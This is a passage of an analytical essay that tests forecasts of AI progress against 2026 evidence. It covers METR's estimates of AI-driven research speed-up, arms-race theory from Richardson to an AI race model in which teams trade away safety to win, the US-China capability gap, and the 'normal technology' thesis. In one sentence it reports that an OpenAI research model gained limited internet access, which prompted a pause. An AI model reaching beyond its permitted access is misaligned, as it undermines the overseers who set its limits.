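She then uses the Cobb-Douglas formula. If computation for experiments stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by a factor of m squared for algorithms to improve m times as fast, which means 4 to 9 times as much labour.

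Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each improvement then takes more work, so keeping up the doubled pace requires a labour gain that grows month by month. Cotra guesses that after several months at that pace, the gain must be about tenfold. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than each having nine assistants.

The answer is sensitive to the starting figure. This table repeats her steps, up to the squaring, for three estimates of the speed-up due to AI. The 1.7 is 1 plus roughly 80% of METR's acceleration of 0.9, and the 1.3 applies the same 80% to the estimate that includes all developers. The last column shows the result if Anthropic also doubled its experimental compute relative to the old trend.

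| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour gain needed | Labour gain if experimental compute also doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.5–3.0 | 6.3–9 | 3.1–4.5 |
| 1.7 | 2.1–2.4 | 4.2–5.8 | 2.1–2.9 |
| 1.3 | 1.5–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 | 1.1–1.3 |

Depending on the row and column of the table, researchers have either become many times as productive or barely changed. Cotra finds it striking that her tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report, about twelvefold. That number comes from informal Slack polls in which employees chose an emoji to show how much the newest model had sped them up, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Because her calculation is also rough, the agreement is only weak evidence for either figure.

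### Other explanations for the acceleration

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, a blogger who at first endorsed METR's findings, disputes Cotra's assumption about experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not experimental compute. Tadepalli thinks experimental compute very likely rose above its trend, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no help from AI.

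Tadepalli also checks what the large labour gains would imply. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer to fire 98% of its researchers rather than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount, or 30% of their team's compute, to keep frontier AI. To convert the headcount answer into a gain in speed, Tadepalli assumes that a team of fast workers beats a larger team of ordinary ones, because people working in parallel duplicate effort. He takes the gain in speed to be about the square root of the equivalent gain in headcount. Losing 40% of the staff leaves 0.6 of them, and the square root of 0.6 is about 0.77, so the answer implies that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast (1/0.77).

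That figure underestimates AI's total contribution, because OpenAI asked about giving up its newest systems and falling back on GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. Tadepalli accepts that the true gain was higher than 1.3, though not by much. The gain plausibly lies somewhere between his number and Cotra's, which are far apart.

The blogger nostalgebraist, an early critic of Cotra's 2020 model, offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The best score on the public index had already begun rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts that acceleration at 90% and dates it to April 2024, around the time companies began training "reasoning" models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nostalgebraist finds that nearly all of it came from OpenAI. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until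 late 2025. So each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credits the first case to AI agents, which weren't good enough then. The simplest reading is that Anthropic adopted the same method later.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI helped start the acceleration. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. OpenAI's case suggests that a company can sustain faster progress for a long time without much help from AI, so the pace alone is about equally likely under either explanation. Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for favouring AI as the explanation.

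In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another reader, dprkay, redrew METR's graph as a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, and found that this also fitted quite well. dprkay's point is that a few dozen months and a handful of models can support several explanations. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that with only public models, one can argue for a single jump and no lasting change in pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that argument hard to maintain, and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

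Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind, which many people had dismissed, now has Gemini models that compete with the models of OpenAI and Anthropic. It appears to have had weaker AI systems to help with its research. If AI assistance were already the main driver of progress, the companies with the best internal models should be increasing their lead. The evidence is only suggestive, because DeepMind has more chips than most, but outsiders can observe whether that lead is growing.

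Davidson thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He thinks a doubled pace with no unusual growth in compute rules out the view that extra labour is nearly useless, but not a shortage that starts later. He also argues that sceptics who deny that AI labour caused the acceleration must accept that research yields more progress per unit of effort than people thought, which raises r. Tadepalli's argument weakens this somewhat, because extra experimental compute would explain the faster pace without AI labour or a higher r.

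### Scoring the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model, which simulates AI automating first coding and then research, provided a proper test of the theory. It produced a full probability distribution in August 2026, before METR published, so no one could decide afterwards what counted as "fast".

From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three forecasters', had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November. The outcome therefore earns the model a Brier score of about 0.92. Someone who had given 30% would have scored 0.49, and the likelihood ratio in their favour is

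0.30 / 0.04 = 7.5

or more, since 4% is an upper limit. A reader who began with even odds between the two should now give the rival about 88%.

That assumes the speed-up really reached 1.7. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3, and AI would account for part of that. A reader who gives even odds that the true figure reached 1.7 should move to about 65%, because a smaller speed-up favours the model.

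The rival who said 30% is hypothetical. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, who studies this question closely, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz says he himself wasn't surprised. The same result would favour the model by up to 4 to 1 against a sceptic who had given the event a 1% chance. The miss counts against this model's numbers, but not against the general idea of feedback in research, which did better than its advocates had expected.

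### Repair or post hoc fitting?

Lifland and his colleagues responded by running the same model many times, with the same parameter ranges, and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" is February 2027. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without automated ones. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching it before 2029, and Lifland's median for the easier milestone of automated coding was January 2030.

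Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from data. Bayesian statistics works the same way, and a forecaster who ignored METR's figure would be a worse one. But filtering assumes that the truth lies somewhere among the model's runs, and fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs had reached 1.7. When so few survive, the forecaster ought to suspect that the model's structure is wrong. Filtering can't reveal that, because it only chooses among runs that share the structure. The typical surviving run is also unusual because its AI systems in September 2026 already judged which research was worth doing as well as a median human researcher, and Anthropic's staff could say whether that is true.

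The forecast date also depends on which observations go into the filter. When the team also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because the rise from 1.2 to 1.7 was less steep than in the typical run that passed the original filter. Choosing between the filters after seeing their dates would be post hoc fitting. The team published both results and listed possible reasons for the model's failure without settling on one.

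By Lakatos's standard, the revision is theoretically progressive because it rules out things the August version allowed, such as an ordinary 2027. It is not yet empirically progressive. The 1.7 figure can't support the filtered model because the team built the model to match it.

### What 2027 will decide

The team used the filtered model and also extended several simpler trends. Other writers have added their own forecasts. Unless otherwise noted in the table, each date is for the superhuman AI researcher.

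| Date | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Median date | Model runs filtered to a speed-up of 1.7 |
| March 2027 | AI makes people's work 2.5 times as valuable | Respondents to METR's survey |
| Mid-2027 | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Benjamin Todd's extension of Anthropic's automation data |
| July or September 2027 | Arrival | Recent pace of progress continues, with no further speed-up |
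| July or December 2027 | Arrival | Growing gain in research speed per point on the index |
| Late 2027 | Arrival | Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does |
| End of 2027 | 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at nearly everything | The team's overall judgment |
| Mid-2028 | Arrival | Staff's reports of their own speed-up |

Almost all the forecasts start from Anthropic, so they share much of their evidence, and their agreement on 2027 is less impressive than it looks. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%, and says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli argues that even a machine that excels at AI research might not quickly master other kinds of expert work, which need data that the research can't supply. METR's assessment measured progress on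 well-specified tasks, so it provides no evidence on that point.

A single missed date would be only weak evidence against a forecast. If one forecaster gives 60% to arrival in 2027 and another gives 20%, and it doesn't arrive, the likelihood ratio favours the second by only 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1. The team's forecasts also assume that no company deliberately slows down, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

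The slope of the index offers a sharper test. If Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time gain from better training methods, its models should keep improving at about twice the old rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is driving its own improvement and the gains outrun the growing difficulty of ideas, the rate should keep rising. METR's interval for the past year extends to 2.8 times the old rate, so only a rate of at least three times the old one between October 2026 and October 2027 would be clearly distinguishable from a constant slope. Without a report of how fast Anthropic's experimental compute grew, the cause of a higher rate could be as ambiguous as the cause of the present one.

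This test needs an index that can still distinguish between strong models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR would also have to persuade Anthropic to give it access again and to publish the compute figures redacted this time.

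## Race theories, from armaments to AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down, while his company, Anthropic, was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. People often explain this kind of behaviour by calling AI a race. Each developer fears that a rival company or country will get there first, so nobody stops, even if everybody would prefer to. The plot of *AI 2027* depends on this pressure, and so do many arguments about AI policy. The idea comes from a century-old theory about armaments, which political scientists have tested against the record of wars.

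### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the war broke out, later wrote that great armaments lead inevitably to war. Richardson cited him, and his model expresses much the same view. As Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets it out, there is one equation for each of two hostile countries:

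dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' stocks of arms, and the left-hand sides are their rates of change. A country arms faster the more arms its rival has (k and l) and slower the more arms it already has to pay for (a and b, which Richardson called fatigue). The constants g and h stand for grievances, which would make a country arm even if its rival had no arms.

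Arms settle at a fixed level if ab, the product of the two countries' fatigue, is greater than kl, the product of their reaction strengths. Otherwise they can grow without limit. American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* describes a race as stabilising only if fatigue and expense outweigh the perceived threat. Suppose both countries have a fatigue of 0.3 and a grievance of 1. If each reacts to the other with a strength of 0.2, both settle at 10 units of arms. If the strength is 0.4, their arms grow without limit.

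Richardson tested the model on the years before 1914. The table shows the total of his figures for the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. He calculated that goodwill between the two alliances would have offset about £195 million of spending, so the last column shows spending above that amount.

| Year | Combined budget (£ million) | Rise on the year before | Excess over £195 million |
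|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199 | | 4 |
| 1910 | 205 | 6 | 10 |
| 1911 | 215 | 10 | 20 |
| 1912 | 239 | 24 | 44 |
| 1913 | 289 | 50 | 94 |

The excess roughly doubles every year, as the equations imply it should when reaction outweighs fatigue. But four yearly rises are very few for testing a line with two adjustable numbers. A worse problem, Smith points out, is that budgets can also grow exponentially when neither country reacts to the other. Generals and arms manufacturers may push up spending at home, or both countries may be responding to a third country.

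The equations also leave out war. Richardson thought that runaway spending would end in war, but in principle it could end in bankruptcy. He knew that many wars had no arms race before them. Of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, he found only 10 for which historians mentioned an arms race.

Researchers who fit the equations to later data can measure arms by budgets, warheads or share of GDP, and can interpret a as fatigue, bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a country adjusts its forces. Smith warns that this freedom lets them keep searching until some version confirms what they already believed. He reports that most surveys of this work found little evidence of stable reactions between rivals. The evidence was stronger for India and Pakistan than for most rivals from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

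Richardson said his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". That makes the theory conditional, as Popper wanted, but it also lets its defenders easily explain away any country that stays out of a race by saying that it stopped to think.

### Do arms races end in war?

The link between races and wars is easier to test than the equations, because researchers can count cases. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each power's arms spending, used it to estimate how fast spending was rising before the dispute, and multiplied the two powers' rates, counting a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes with an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the 71 without one.

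The political scientist Paul Diehl tried to replicate this with adjusted coding. His reply, *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983), which has the same main title as the original, found that only 25% of disputes with a mutual build-up led to war, and that almost 77% of the wars had no arms race before them. The debate looked settled in his favour until Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, combined the competing measures and lists of disputes and found a positive link in every combination. The political scientist Miller (2025) has since repeated the analysis with newer data on confrontations between rival states.

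The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more often a race preceded the disputes that became wars than the disputes that didn't.

| Study | Wars among disputes with a race | Wars among disputes without | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 12.9 |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) | 1.9 |
| Sample, one of several tests | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 2.6 |
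| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.8 |

The counts given here for Diehl match his percentages and his total of 86 disputes. Miller's copy of the table gives 3 of 13 and 9 of 73, apparently because two cells were swapped.

Much of Wallace's result came from how he defined a race. He multiplied the two powers' growth rates in military spending, which can produce a high score when only one side is arming rapidly. If one power's spending grows by 30% a year and the other's by 4%, the product is 120, compared with 100 if both grow by 10%. Wallace never published the measure itself, and Diehl could not reproduce it.

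Wallace also split the world wars into pairs of countries, so a war of three allies against two would enter his table as six wars. He even counted the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war was already under way. Counting one war several times is the same mistake as treating five closely connected Western countries as five tests of Turchin's forecast. Diehl's version has half as many wars, 13 against 26. But merging pairs can't explain why wars without a race rose from 3 to 10, so the increase must come from the new definition of a race or from changes to the list of disputes.

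The choice of disputes also mattered. For the row in the table, Sample applied Diehl's index of arms races to a list of disputes three times as long. The share of disputes with an arms race that ended in war barely changed, from 25% to 26%, but the share of other disputes that ended in war fell from 14% to 8%. A gap like Diehl's would appear by chance about 30% of the time, while a gap like Sample's, with more cases, would appear about once in three thousand. Diehl had too few cases to show that no link existed. Those results are compatible with the link Sample found, though not with the one Wallace found.

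Sample found that removing the disputed pairs from the world wars barely changed her results. She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had both counted as ending peacefully were between countries that were at war within five years. Short windows can therefore miss wars that follow a race, but a fair comparison would also need to track disputes without a race for the same five years.

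A modest link between arms build-ups and war survives. In Miller's data, about 9% of all confrontations became wars, and a mutual build-up raises that to 21%, so most confrontations with a build-up still ended without war. Miller warns that his measure of build-ups is unfinished and shouldn't be used uncritically. He also notes that Wallace's critics did not show the opposite, that arming keeps the peace.

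These tables don't show that arms races cause wars. Countries that expect to fight buy weapons, so the build-up may be a symptom of their quarrel. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by asking researchers to work out whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious.

### A model of the AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which the danger is a winner that builds a powerful AI carelessly, rather than a war. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

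A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams go on cutting until the gain equals the cost:

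se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

When μ is at least en, where e is the rivals' enmity and n is their number, no rival gains by cutting safety precautions, and safety is complete. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with both e and n.

If every team can see every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), it takes 30% of the possible precautions. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take the biggest risks.

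The table applies the formulas with μ = 2, so the difference between the best and worst possible teams counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only itself | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More knowledge makes disaster more likely in every row, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. Adding teams usually does too. But if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill, extra teams can help, because the best of five teams is less likely than the best of two to be weak enough to take risks. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

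The model assumes that one team wins, that each team chooses its level of safety only once, and that all teams feel equal enmity toward each other. No team can stop halfway, and no government can intervene. Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, so the percentages only illustrate the theory. Evidence can still contradict the model's predictions about the direction of effects. The most useful of these is that a leader becomes more careless as its closest rival catches up.

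### How close the leaders are

The popular claim that AI is an arms race combines the claims that the leaders are close, that rivalry makes them skimp on safety, that nobody will slow down alone, and that governments will eventually take over. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

Published figures for the gap between American and Chinese models seem to contradict each other. Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (ranging from four to fourteen). In November 2026, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Other reports suggest the race is nearly level. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in April, citing Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October.

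These figures may describe much the same gap. When the AI Futures Project updated its model in August, the best score on Epoch's index was 161 and was rising by about 15 points a year. An AI model scoring 3% lower would be about five points, or four months, behind. A percentage is also a poor measure here because the index's zero is arbitrary. If Epoch added 100 points to every score, the 3% gap would shrink to less than 2% even though the models hadn't changed.

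Measuring the gap in months is also difficult because models arrive in jumps, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American models score 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in December. The gap is eleven months if measured from the weaker American model and five if measured from the stronger one. The method scaling01 prefers is to fit a smooth line through the American scores, which puts the gap at eight months.

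By Epoch's measure, then, China is behind, but not far behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could widen to nine months as American export controls and a crackdown on distillation hurt Chinese laboratories. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

Few people who call AI a race have said how small the gap between competitors must be for it to count as one. Wang thinks a lead of months is a reason for Americans to try to pull ahead, and someone else could say a two-year lead is a reason to protect it. If a gap of any size counts as evidence of a race, we can't test the theory by measuring the gap.

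The closest rivals are in the same country. According to an assessment of *AI 2027*, the leading American company was at most two months ahead of other American companies at the end of 2025. In the model, when all competitors can see one another's abilities, only the leader's distance from the runner-up matters. By that reasoning, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have more to fear from one another than from China.

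### Safety and slowing down

Good evidence that rivalry reduces safety effort is scarce. In *AI 2027*, the leading company is secure against criminal gangs and disloyal employees by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project judged in August that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached that level, although their protection of the models themselves might be better than their security overall. But companies without rivals also neglect security, so this shortfall could have other causes. A fair test would need to measure safety effort, such as the share of computing power used for safety research or the days of testing before a release, as the gap between rivals changed.

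There is more evidence about companies slowing down alone. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), adds that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access. The pause contradicts a strict theory in which no company ever stops while its rivals carry on.

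A weaker race theory can accommodate OpenAI's eleven-day pause. Eleven days is about 5% of a seven-month lead over China but nearly a fifth of a two-month lead over an American rival, so the pause was a real sacrifice. But OpenAI was reacting to an accident and soon resumed. A supporter of the race theory could say that companies pause for accidents but never to give up a lead. That refinement is reasonable, and it is testable because one long pause without an accident would refute it.

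Amodei asks for a slowdown while speeding up, and this is harder to use as evidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists have long applied to armaments, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In an assurance game, each side would rather slow down if the other does too, and races only because it can't be sure the other will. Amodei's conduct fits both games, and it also fits a company that wants credit for caution without slowing down, so the likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations is close to 1.

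A believable agreement would show whether a race is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because players would keep to it in the first and try to cheat in the second. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure would be easy to game.

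That is more than a pure prisoner's dilemma would predict, though offering to talk is easy and nobody has yet given anything up. It also exposes a tension in the model. Companies can't check one another's compliance unless they publish what their systems can do, and in the model publishing makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might keep their knowledge secret, but conceded in a footnote that secrecy makes trust, and therefore agreement, harder.

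### Governments, and the record of *Situational Awareness*

Governments have so far raced less than the theory requires. *AI 2027* forecast a Chinese mobilisation, but by August 2026 its authors had seen no sign of one, though they expected that some people in China, as elsewhere, had begun to take very powerful AI seriously. But the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes the United States and China as racing to build stronger models while voicing concern about them. Critics of the race theory reply that Beijing has discouraged or delayed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, which a government in a hurry to build AGI would be unlikely to do.

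The best-known statement of the race theory is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, published in June 2024. He predicted AGI by 2027 and argued that the United States had to win a contest with China by locking down its laboratories. Two years later, the maintainer of an online scorecard graded eight of his predictions.

| Prediction | Grade in mid-2026 |
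|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | On track |
| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of his figures |
| Open models fade, and secret algorithms give America a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| A formal US government project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
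| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Aschenbrenner's predictions that are on track all concern computing power, money and ability. They support his reading of the trends, but would have come out the same if no Chinese laboratory existed. The one prediction he clearly got wrong concerns the race, specifically the gap between open and closed models. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the model. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones.

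This weakens his case for secrecy. Guarding the weights denies a rival a capability only if the rival can't soon get something similar elsewhere. If a comparable model is free to download a few months later, a lockdown does little more than delay the rival. Distillation weakens his case further, because a rival with access to a model's answers can use them to copy part of its ability.

One commenter defended Aschenbrenner by objecting that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly believe closed models have a lasting advantage. The narrower claim that the very best models would stay closed has also held up. The grader chose the broad reading because Aschenbrenner's policies depend on it, which seems right, and said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict. That condition is demanding, because the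 widest gap Epoch has recorded for Chinese models since 2023 was 14 months, and a lag of most of two years would presumably already feel like fading to those behind.

An earlier evaluation, from March 2026, identified a different prediction as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous estimate in March was $60 billion. But his deadline was still three months away, and at tenfold growth a year, the pace that the AI Futures Project reports for Anthropic over several years, revenue would grow from $60 billion to $100 billion in under three months. The two evaluations are also not fully independent, since both relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude for research.

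### Which race?

Richardson's critics asked whether countries were reacting to each other or to pressures at home, and the same doubt applies to AI. American companies may be spending so much because customers pay for better models and other American companies are close behind. Their budgets would then rise alongside China's even if neither country were reacting to the other. Defenders of the race theory can answer that companies have mixed motives, and that fear of China affects what governments permit even if it doesn't drive the spending.

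The export controls may help show whether the AI race is mainly between countries or between companies. If they widen China's lag from seven months to nine or more, while the leading American companies stay within two months of one another, a race between countries should ease. American companies could then test their models for longer, and their government would have less reason to hurry them. If the race is mainly commercial, the companies should behave as before. Researchers would need to choose a measure of caution beforehand. They could use the number of days between the end of a model's training and its release, provided that companies report both dates.

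## "AI as normal technology" and the economic data

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society about as deeply as those did and about as slowly, over decades. They doubt that whoever builds the strongest AI could soon transform an economy with it. A seven-month lead over China would matter a great deal if that were possible, but hardly at all if the change takes decades.

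### From invention to use

Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn the methods into products. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products, and wide use may require new workplaces, habits and laws. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure, from benchmarks for methods to economic statistics for the final stage. Each stage also has its own speed limits, so a breakthrough in the laboratory doesn't speed up the rest, and a jump in benchmark scores is poor evidence about GDP.

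"AI as Normal Technology" takes its main historical case from the economist Paul David. Electric dynamos barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, which also meant hiring, training and supervising workers differently.

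AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect the illness early.

Even ordinary office use was light. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125% and 0.875%.

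### What the thesis forbids

The essay makes claims about both what AI will be able to do and how fast people will use it. A result can contradict one kind of claim without contradicting the other. The table also includes claims that Kapoor and Narayanan later made jointly with the *AI 2027* team.

| Claim | Kind | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests | Capability | Clear, repeated wins over trained teams with simple tools |
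| AI won't independently discover new science by early 2029 (joint) | Capability | One such discovery |
| Until AI can match top people at virtually everything, it won't work alone for long periods (joint) | Capability | Long unsupervised work by lesser systems |
| AI will spread slowly in high-stakes work | Diffusion | Modern AI widely making medical or legal decisions within a few years |
| Economic effects will take decades | Diffusion | A sudden rise in productivity across many industries |

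The capability claims are fairly easy to check, but the diffusion claims, which are central to the thesis, set no numerical threshold for "sudden". Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving normally, but they gave no probabilities.

In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and said the thesis seemed "almost tautological" to many readers, by which they meant that most people already accept its account of how technology affects society. Popper would have objected that a tautology rules out nothing. They declined to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, on the grounds that such scenarios make sense only to people who expect superintelligence, but they did say that 2027 would look "pretty much like" 2025.

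The LessWrong post *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects more sharply, granting that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denying that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. If so, slow early adoption is weak evidence for the "normal technology" thesis. Dynamos couldn't help a factory owner redesign the factory, but people who expect fast adoption think sufficiently capable AI could. According to Sarma and colleagues, these people expect such systems to learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, which would make today's productivity figures uninformative about what comes later.

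### What the two camps agreed in writing

Participants in a two-day workshop in July 2025 looked for a near-term prediction on which the two camps strongly disagreed, but failed to find one. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then brought authors from both camps together to write a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

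They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. They all thought that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, that most existing benchmarks might saturate by 2027 or 2028, and that AI might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Kapoor and Narayanan also agreed that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the decade, their view will have failed.

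That last concession is the most valuable part of the statement because it specifies an outcome and a deadline. Predictions that both sides share can't help decide between the theories. Both sides knew this and said they were working together on measures that would distinguish the two futures sooner.

The *AI 2027* team has since changed its forecast. In November 2025 its three signatories gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. A year later the team gave roughly even odds that AI would beat top experts at nearly everything by the end of 2027. Kapoor and Narayanan would presumably put that probability close to zero. If no such system exists by then, the evidence will favour their view over the team's by about 2 to 1, but if one does, the evidence against them will be overwhelming.

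### Capability claims that 2026 has overtaken

The joint prediction that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029 has failed. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in the theory of computation, with a machine-checked proof (Fortnow 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*). Anthropic (2026) reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core of the company's refutation with no human input. The joint statement did not limit "science" to work that needs experiments, though someone could define it that way.

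The prediction that AI wouldn't work alone for long periods has failed too, unless strong AGI already exists. In a May 2026 post, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors criticised Google's report that its agents had built an operating system for $916, complaining that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that there was mounting evidence of agents working on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

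They also claimed in their 2025 guide that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since made that claim look much weaker, although researchers dispute how much of the acceleration AI caused.

Some capability claims haven't been refuted so far. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that there were "relatively few" real-world cognitive tasks in which AI could race past people as it had in chess, and adding mathematics to the list doesn't contradict that. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are hard to score because they didn't specify how much to allow for minor human failings, such as impatience.

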